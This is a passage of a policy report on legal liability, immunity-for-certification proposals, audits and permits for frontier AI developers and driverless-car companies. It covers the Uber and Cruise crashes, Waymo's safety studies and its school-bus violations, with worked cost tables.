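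The bill would have left the developer liable for injuring 99 people through ordinary carelessness but not for injuring 100. Yet a large developer could pay for many disasters above that threshold. At $10 million per death, 100 deaths come to $1 billion, less than Anthropic paid for the pirated books. A defender could argue that victims would give up only claims they could never fully collect, but that applies only to the largest disasters.

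By May, OpenAI had disavowed the liability shield and joined Anthropic in supporting a stronger bill, SB 315, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028.

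The Illinois law offers no immunity from lawsuits, but it directly helps few bystanders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it gives victims no new right to sue. The attorney general can seek penalties from developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Each developer writes its own safety framework on topics the law prescribes, and the auditor checks whether the developer complies with it.

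The law also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people and injured 27, fell below the casualty threshold, so a developer could pass every audit without having considered how to prevent an attack of that size.

Anthropic has since asked for something closer to an operating permit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who wants qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under his plan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. For a leading developer, that would be a far larger threat than a $3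 million fine. Anthropic also proposes that the evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and be free to publish criticism. In Gujarat, however, independence also depended on who assigned the auditor.

### What a bystander gives up, and what they get

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three ways of dealing with harm from AI agents. The stick is liability, the carrot is immunity in return for safety measures, and the net is a fund that pays victims regardless of fault.

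Haykel takes immunity seriously as an incentive because each of the alternatives has problems. A victim may be unable to trace a harm through a chain of developers and deployers, and courts have no settled standard of care for AI. Immunity could also ease Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure, because a developer could show an auditor its worst test results without giving evidence to a future plaintiff. Supporters of SB 813 added that independent experts could update their standards faster than a government agency could.

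The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that immunity would give companies a reason not to look for dangers. Under the original bill, a company using a certified system would be liable only for intentional misconduct, so it would be safest if it never learned of a danger. Once certified, a developer would also gain little from doing more than the certificate required. Haykel adds that an audit of a fast-changing technology may be out of date within weeks or months. The state's trial lawyers have an obvious interest in lawsuits, but they made a good point against immunity. A company that has met a sound standard can already tell the jury so, and it needs immunity only if the jury isn't persuaded.

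The robot example shows how much the certificate's quality matters. Suppose again that strict liability applies and half of valid claims fail. An honest certificate requires the $40,000 precautions, while a lax one requires none. The figures are yearly averages and exclude certification fees.

| Arrangement | Harm to pedestrians | Compensation they receive | Loss they bear | Company's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
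| Lawsuits only | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Honest certificate with immunity | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Lax certificate with immunity | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Compulsory precautions, lawsuits continue | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $65,000 |
| Honest certificate with immunity and a fund that pays victims in full | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $90,000 |

When the certificate is honest and the company is immune from liability, pedestrians suffer half as many injuries but receive no compensation for those that still occur. Financially, they are no better or worse off than before. They might still prefer this, since most people would rather avoid an injury than be compensated for it, but the people who are still injured go without compensation so that everyone else can be safer. If the certificate is lax, pedestrians lose their compensation and gain nothing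 in return.

A company free to choose would accept either kind of immunity but prefer the lax certificate. It would not volunteer for the compulsory precautions or the fund, because they cost it more than the $50,000 it expects to pay now. So the law would have to require the two arrangements that leave pedestrians best off.

A voluntary exchange works worst where bystanders need it most. Few victims of the camera leak would ever claim, so they would lose almost nothing by giving up their claims in return for better security. But the company wouldn't spend $40,000 on security to avoid an expected bill of $2,000.

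The fund in the last row resembles schemes that already exist. America's vaccine injury programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, and claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The federal oil-spill fund can pay victims first and then recover the money from the polluter, so the polluter still has a reason to prevent spills. Haykel thinks these schemes would be difficult to copy for AI because nobody has enough data to set the contributions, the safest developers may stay out of a voluntary fund, and companies may become careless if everyone shares the cost. Proof would also remain a problem, since a job applicant would still have to show that the software had treated them unfairly.

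Other compromises grant narrower immunity. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect developers that publish detailed information about their systems, but only from claims over errors the systems make while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, is using them. If an engineer used such a system to design a balcony and it collapsed because of a design error, someone hurt in the collapse could still sue the engineer. That is better for the victim than SB 813's original shield, but it leaves the engineer paying for mistakes that only the developer could have prevented. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025.

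Another option is to cap damages. If certified robot companies owed at most $2 million per injury, pedestrians in the example would receive an average of $5,000 a year instead of $25,000. The cap makes the company's worst case predictable, but people with the most serious injuries lose the most.

The most promising compromise for bystanders, which Haykel takes from Weil, would make a certified developer immune only from claims by its customers and users. A restaurant that leases a robot would have to rely on its contract, but a pedestrian hurt by the robot could still sue because they have no contract to rely on.

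Such a limited shield could still attract companies. Suppose claims from restaurants cost the robot company another $30,000 a year, so it expects to pay $80,000 in all. With a certificate, it would spend $40,000 on precautions and $25,000 on pedestrians' claims, saving $15,000 before fees. If Dean Ball is right that most losses from AI will arise between companies that do business with each other, immunity from those companies' claims should be a large enough reward, and legislators don't need to add immunity from bystanders' claims.

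## What permits and road regulators have done for people outside driverless cars

Driverless cars have killed and injured people who weren't riding in them, and the companies responsible have faced injury claims and the loss of their permission to operate the cars. Two accidents, in 2018 and 2023, allow a rough comparison of how much the claims and the loss of permission cost the companies.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

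On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

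The system registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait a second before braking, and to leave emergency braking to Vasquez if the car could no longer stop in time. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

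The NTSB, the federal board that investigates serious crashes, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety management, Herzberg's decision to cross there (she had taken methamphetamine) and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division. The previous autumn it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. In those they did check over about ten months, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using a phone.

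The NTSB learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor, but one car drove into a bollard in a bicycle lane.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within 11 days of her death. Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018) reported that neither side disclosed the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much Uber paid. The NTSB published its findings a year and a half later. They would have been of limited use to the family in court, because federal law bars the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages.

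A year after the crash, an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. She gave no reasons (Jones Day, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

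Uber had no Arizona permit to lose because the state didn't require one, which was part of Arizona's appeal to the company. In December 2016, Uber started testing in San Francisco without the permit California required. California cancelled the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and the company moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. IEEE Spectrum reports that Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing there. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death.

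By then Uber had already stopped testing everywhere. When it started again in Pittsburgh that December, it had made several changes:

- It left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and let its own system brake hard even when that could only soften a collision.
- It programmed the system to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere.
- It put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera that alerted a supervisor if the one at the wheel looked away.
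- It created a separate safety department.

When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and didn't hit Herzberg.

The injury claim probably had little to do with these changes, since Uber had settled it in March. Another death would have meant another claim, but Uber also needed officials and the public to accept its cars again, and federal investigators were now asking about each fault. It restarted on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 miles per hour, which suggests that it was trying to win back trust.

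In December 2020 Uber sold the unit in a deal that valued it at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). The death was one of several reasons. The Irish Times' *Uber sells self-driving car division to Aurora Innovation* also mentions a damaging lawsuit by Waymo, a competitor owned by Alphabet, and investors tired of the cost and the long wait.

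### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise, the robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), had much more to lose. In August 2023 California let Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, day and night. A week later one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the company halve its fleet while officials investigated.

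On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, but she survived.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit on the grounds that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The same day, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides who may carry passengers, suspended the permit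 it had issued to Cruise.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, gave a milder account. It found that Cruise had meant to play the whole video at its meetings with regulators, but poor connections sometimes prevented this. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise's staff never pointed out the dragging because they wanted to let the "video speak for itself". The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel also worked for GM, and that its report barely covered GM's part in the affair.

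Penalties followed over the next year:

- The CPUC collected $112,500, its maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days that Cruise had withheld the information (Claims Journal (2024)). Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million penalty, regular reports and quarterly meetings, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*.
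- Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. In return, prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, as described in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million (Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*).

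Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in every other state. It recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

### Did the lost permit end Cruise?

| | Uber in Tempe | Cruise in San Francisco |
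|---|---|---|
| Payment to the victim or family | Not disclosed | Reportedly $8–12 million |
| Fines | None reported | About $2.1 million |
| Permission to drive | Arizona suspended testing after 8 days | California suspended permits after 22 days |
| The business afterwards | Sold at a value of $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion | Closed after GM had invested more than $10 billion |

The injury claim and the fines together cost Cruise at most about $14 million. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by giving up robotaxis, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*, so it was spending more than $14 million on them every week. The claim and the fines were too small to explain why GM closed the business.

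The suspension may not be why Cruise closed. *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (Mathews, 2024) reported that GM blamed the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. Mathews pointed out the next day that GM's executives had spent more than a year promising that the robotaxis would return. Cruise was resuming operations when GM withdrew. GM had invested more than $10 billion in total, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024). Perhaps GM would have given up eventually even without the accident.

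Competition had increased partly because of the suspension. Waymo kept its permits, and by the time GM left, Waymo was selling more than 150,000 rides a week, while Cruise had lost a year. If the suspension cost GM even 1% of what it had invested, or $100 million, that would be about seven times the fines and the settlement combined. In the company's formula, the chance of losing the permit multiplied by its value (r · V) was much larger than anything the injured woman could claim.

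Yet this enormous threat hadn't led Cruise to make its cars check for someone underneath before pulling over. The formula assumes that a company knows its own risks, and Cruise seems not to have thought of this one. A threat can't make a company guard against an accident it hasn't imagined, though it can give the company a reason to look harder for risks.

A valuable permit also gives a company more reason to hide an accident. Fines of about $2 million were small compared with the business Cruise would have saved if nobody had found out. Cruise failed to hide the dragging because a second agency knew about it and told the DMV. It might have succeeded if there had been only one regulator or no witnesses.

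### Are driverless cars safer for people outside them?

Waymo has driven far more than any other American robotaxi company, and most of the evidence comes from its own researchers. In a peer-reviewed study of 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared Waymo's crash rate with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later study of crash types, reports their finding that, per mile, Waymo's cars were in 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes recorded by the police.

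The same team extended the comparison in 2025 to 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent than the human benchmark, and those involving cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% less frequent.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used a different measure, claims by third parties against the car's liability insurance. Their second study covered 25.3 million miles and compared Waymo with human drivers insured in the same postal areas, and separately with people driving recent models with automatic braking and similar aids. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

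| Compared with | Property-damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Drivers of the latest cars | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

The injury figure is based on two claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. With so few claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, though even 72% would be large.

Waymo employees wrote the crash studies and helped write the insurance study, and Swiss Re does business with Waymo. The crash reports are public, so other researchers can check much of the work, but they still have to trust Waymo's mileage figures. They can also dispute the benchmark, because people don't report every minor crash to the police and Kusano and colleagues had to estimate how many human crashes were missing. Waymo also chose where its cars drove, and for most of this period it didn't carry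 paying passengers on motorways.

A common objection to robotaxi injury counts matters less for bystanders. A robotaxi has no driver to injure and often no passengers, which lowers its total injury count even if it crashes just as often, but can't explain fewer injured pedestrians.

None of these studies provides much evidence about deaths. US crashes kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would produce less than one death. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, but average driving over that distance would still produce only two or three.

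*Where ADS Crashes Differ* is meant to avoid relying on the companies' mileage figures. It covers every company that reports driverless crashes and measures what share of those crashes are of each type. The results broadly agree with Waymo's studies. For example, intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. But this method can't show whether a company has few crashes or many.

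### Does the law deserve the credit?

Legal pressure probably doesn't explain why Waymo's robotaxis crashed much less often than Cruise's. Both companies carried passengers in San Francisco under the same permits and the same tort law, and both had rich parent companies that could pay damages. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared their early records. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had about 14 crashes per million miles, slightly fewer than human Uber drivers, while Cruise's had about 60.

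Cruise had driven less than a million of these miles, most crashes were minor, and human drivers' crash rate was much higher in a benchmark from Cruise's own reports than in Uber's figures. Even so, a fourfold difference between two companies under the same law must come mostly from something other than the law. Waymo had been working on driverless cars since 2009 and expanded more slowly than Cruise.

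The savings on ordinary injury claims are also too small to explain how much Waymo spends on safety. Based on the Swiss Re figures, its cars avoided about 24 injury claims in 25.3 million miles. The average American car injury claim paid about $26,500 in 2022, so Waymo saved roughly $640,000, or 2.5 cents a mile. Even if people claimed ten times as much from a company as rich as Alphabet, the savings would be only 25 cents a mile. Investors put $5.6 billion into Waymo in October 2024 alone.

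Rare, very large awards, such as the $242.6 million verdict over Tesla's Autopilot, could matter more, and so could losing a permit. Investors are funding Waymo because it hopes to sell rides for decades, which it can't do if officials or the public turn against it. That gives Waymo a strong reason to protect pedestrians, and that reason comes partly from the law.

Some of the protection for people outside Waymo's cars also comes from its customers' interest in their own safety. A sensor that spots a cyclist early spares the passenger a crash too, except in rare dilemmas like those in the Bonnefon surveys. By contrast, a lower bonnet on a pickup mainly helps the people outside.

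A proper test would compare similar companies with and without the threat of losing a permit. Comparing California with Arizona, which has asked for much less, would not work because Waymo uses much the same software in both states. Anything Waymo does to satisfy California also protects people in Phoenix, so the comparison would find no difference even if California's rules had worked very well.

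### America's federal rules

No US federal agency has to approve a self-driving system before a company uses it. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and seat belts but include no driving test for software. NHTSA acts mostly afterwards, by investigating defects and pressing companies to recall vehicles, and a recall can be just a software update.

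NHTSA needs information to find defects. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB recommended that companies testing self-driving cars be required to submit a safety assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate it. NHTSA had made these assessments voluntary. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and much of the public data comes from these reports. It relaxed some of the reporting requirements in 2025. The reports don't include incidents in which a car frightens a pedestrian without touching anyone.

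In 2026 the US government proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). This would make it easier to sell a car with no driver's seat, though it would not necessarily make the car more dangerous. In July, after a series of mishaps, officials were also drafting the first requirements for how automated cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

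Two bills in Congress would affect bystanders. Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would set national standards to stop robotaxis from getting in the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026)). If a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the injury to the person waiting for it would never show up in crash data, and that person would have a hard time proving what harm the delay had caused. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would require companies to explain in writing why their systems are safe, but would limit the states' power to regulate how those systems perform. If it weakened state permits, it would remove the threat that hurt Cruise the most.

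### California's permits and Britain's insurers

California requires driverless car companies to get a DMV permit for each stage, from testing with a safety driver to commercial service, and a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Companies must also have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. This would help someone injured by a car from a company with less money than Waymo, but $5 million is less than Cruise reportedly paid one pedestrian.

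Suspending a permit is a drastic response to a minor offence, but until recently the police had almost no milder option. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had to let it go because there was no driver to ticket. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can send the company a **notice of noncompliance**, which the company must report to the DMV. The notice carries no fine and has consequences for the company only if the DMV acts on a pattern of notices, for instance by limiting the size of the company's fleet.

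Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than either American system. The government must authorise a vehicle before anyone can use it as self-driving, and a named company is then responsible for how it drives. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The draft principles include protecting vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, according to the *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) by ITS UK, an industry association that supports the principles. The act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities, with heavier penalties if someone has died or been seriously injured, so a company in Cruise's position could face more than a fine in Britain.

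Local authorities also have some power. A company that wants to run a taxi-like service in London needs consent from the city's transport authority, and the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) treats reducing road danger as one of the criteria for consent.

An injured pedestrian benefits most directly from a rule that Parliament passed in 2018 and kept in the new system. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but doesn't have to find a fault in the software or work out which company made it. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. It can also reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame, as it might for someone who stepped into the road at night away from a crossing.

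An insurer-pays-first rule could change the developer's behaviour as well as the victim's finances. In the robot example, the $40,000 precautions weren't worth buying when half of valid claims failed, because they saved the company only $25,000 a year. If the rule raised the success rate to 90%, they would save $45,000, and the company would buy them. But the insurer must either recover its money from the company that can fix the software or charge that company a premium based on its record. Driverless cars produce enough crash data to set such premiums, as Schwarcz and Wolff pointed out.

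| | US federal rules | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before driverless service | None for the driving system | Permits from the DMV and the CPUC | Government authorisation |
| How a pedestrian gets paid | Left to state law | Settlement or lawsuit | The car's insurer pays first |
| Response to bad driving when nobody is hurt | Investigation, recall | Notice of noncompliance, restrictions, suspension | Fines, restrictions, loss of authorisation |

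British ministers don't expect the full authorisation system to be running until the second half of 2027. Its rules look better for bystanders than America's, but they have barely been tested, whereas California has already applied its rules to a serious accident and a company that wasn't candid about it.

### Driving past school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025 Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past them. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis*. Nobody had an injury to sue over, so any pressure on Waymo had to come from officials and bad publicity.

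NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of Waymo's cars going around a stopped bus. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo told NHTSA that it had corrected the software on all affected cars by 17 November, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. This was quick compared with the years General Motors took to act on its ignition switches.

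But the violations continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March.

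Neither statement settles whether the new software helped. Waymo was expanding fast, and if the software halved the rate of violations per school bus encountered but Waymo's cars met three times as many buses afterwards, 60% of the incidents would still have come after the change. But the months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The public can't work out the rate because NHTSA hasn't released its total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

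The people with the most at stake had little say. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. Texas law stops cities from making their own rules for driverless cars, and in 2025 the state didn't yet require companies to have its authorisation. Fines would have put little pressure on Waymo. The maximum in Texas for a first offence of passing a school bus is $1,250, so 19 such fines would total $23,750. Parking its whole fleet for several hours every school day would probably have cost Waymo more than that in a week.

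Waymo still corrected its software, twice if the later improvement is real, even though doing nothing would have had almost no immediate consequences for the company. It may have feared what would happen to its business if one of its cars killed a child after months of warnings. But NHTSA took more than a year to move from the first investigation to the second, and Waymo's cars stayed on the road throughout.

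A collision near another school drew a faster response. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation within days. Waymo said that the car had slowed from 17 to less than 6 miles per hour, and estimated, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The estimate may well be right, but to check it an investigator would need the car's data and an independent judgement of what a careful driver would have done beside a school, where children are likely to run into the road.
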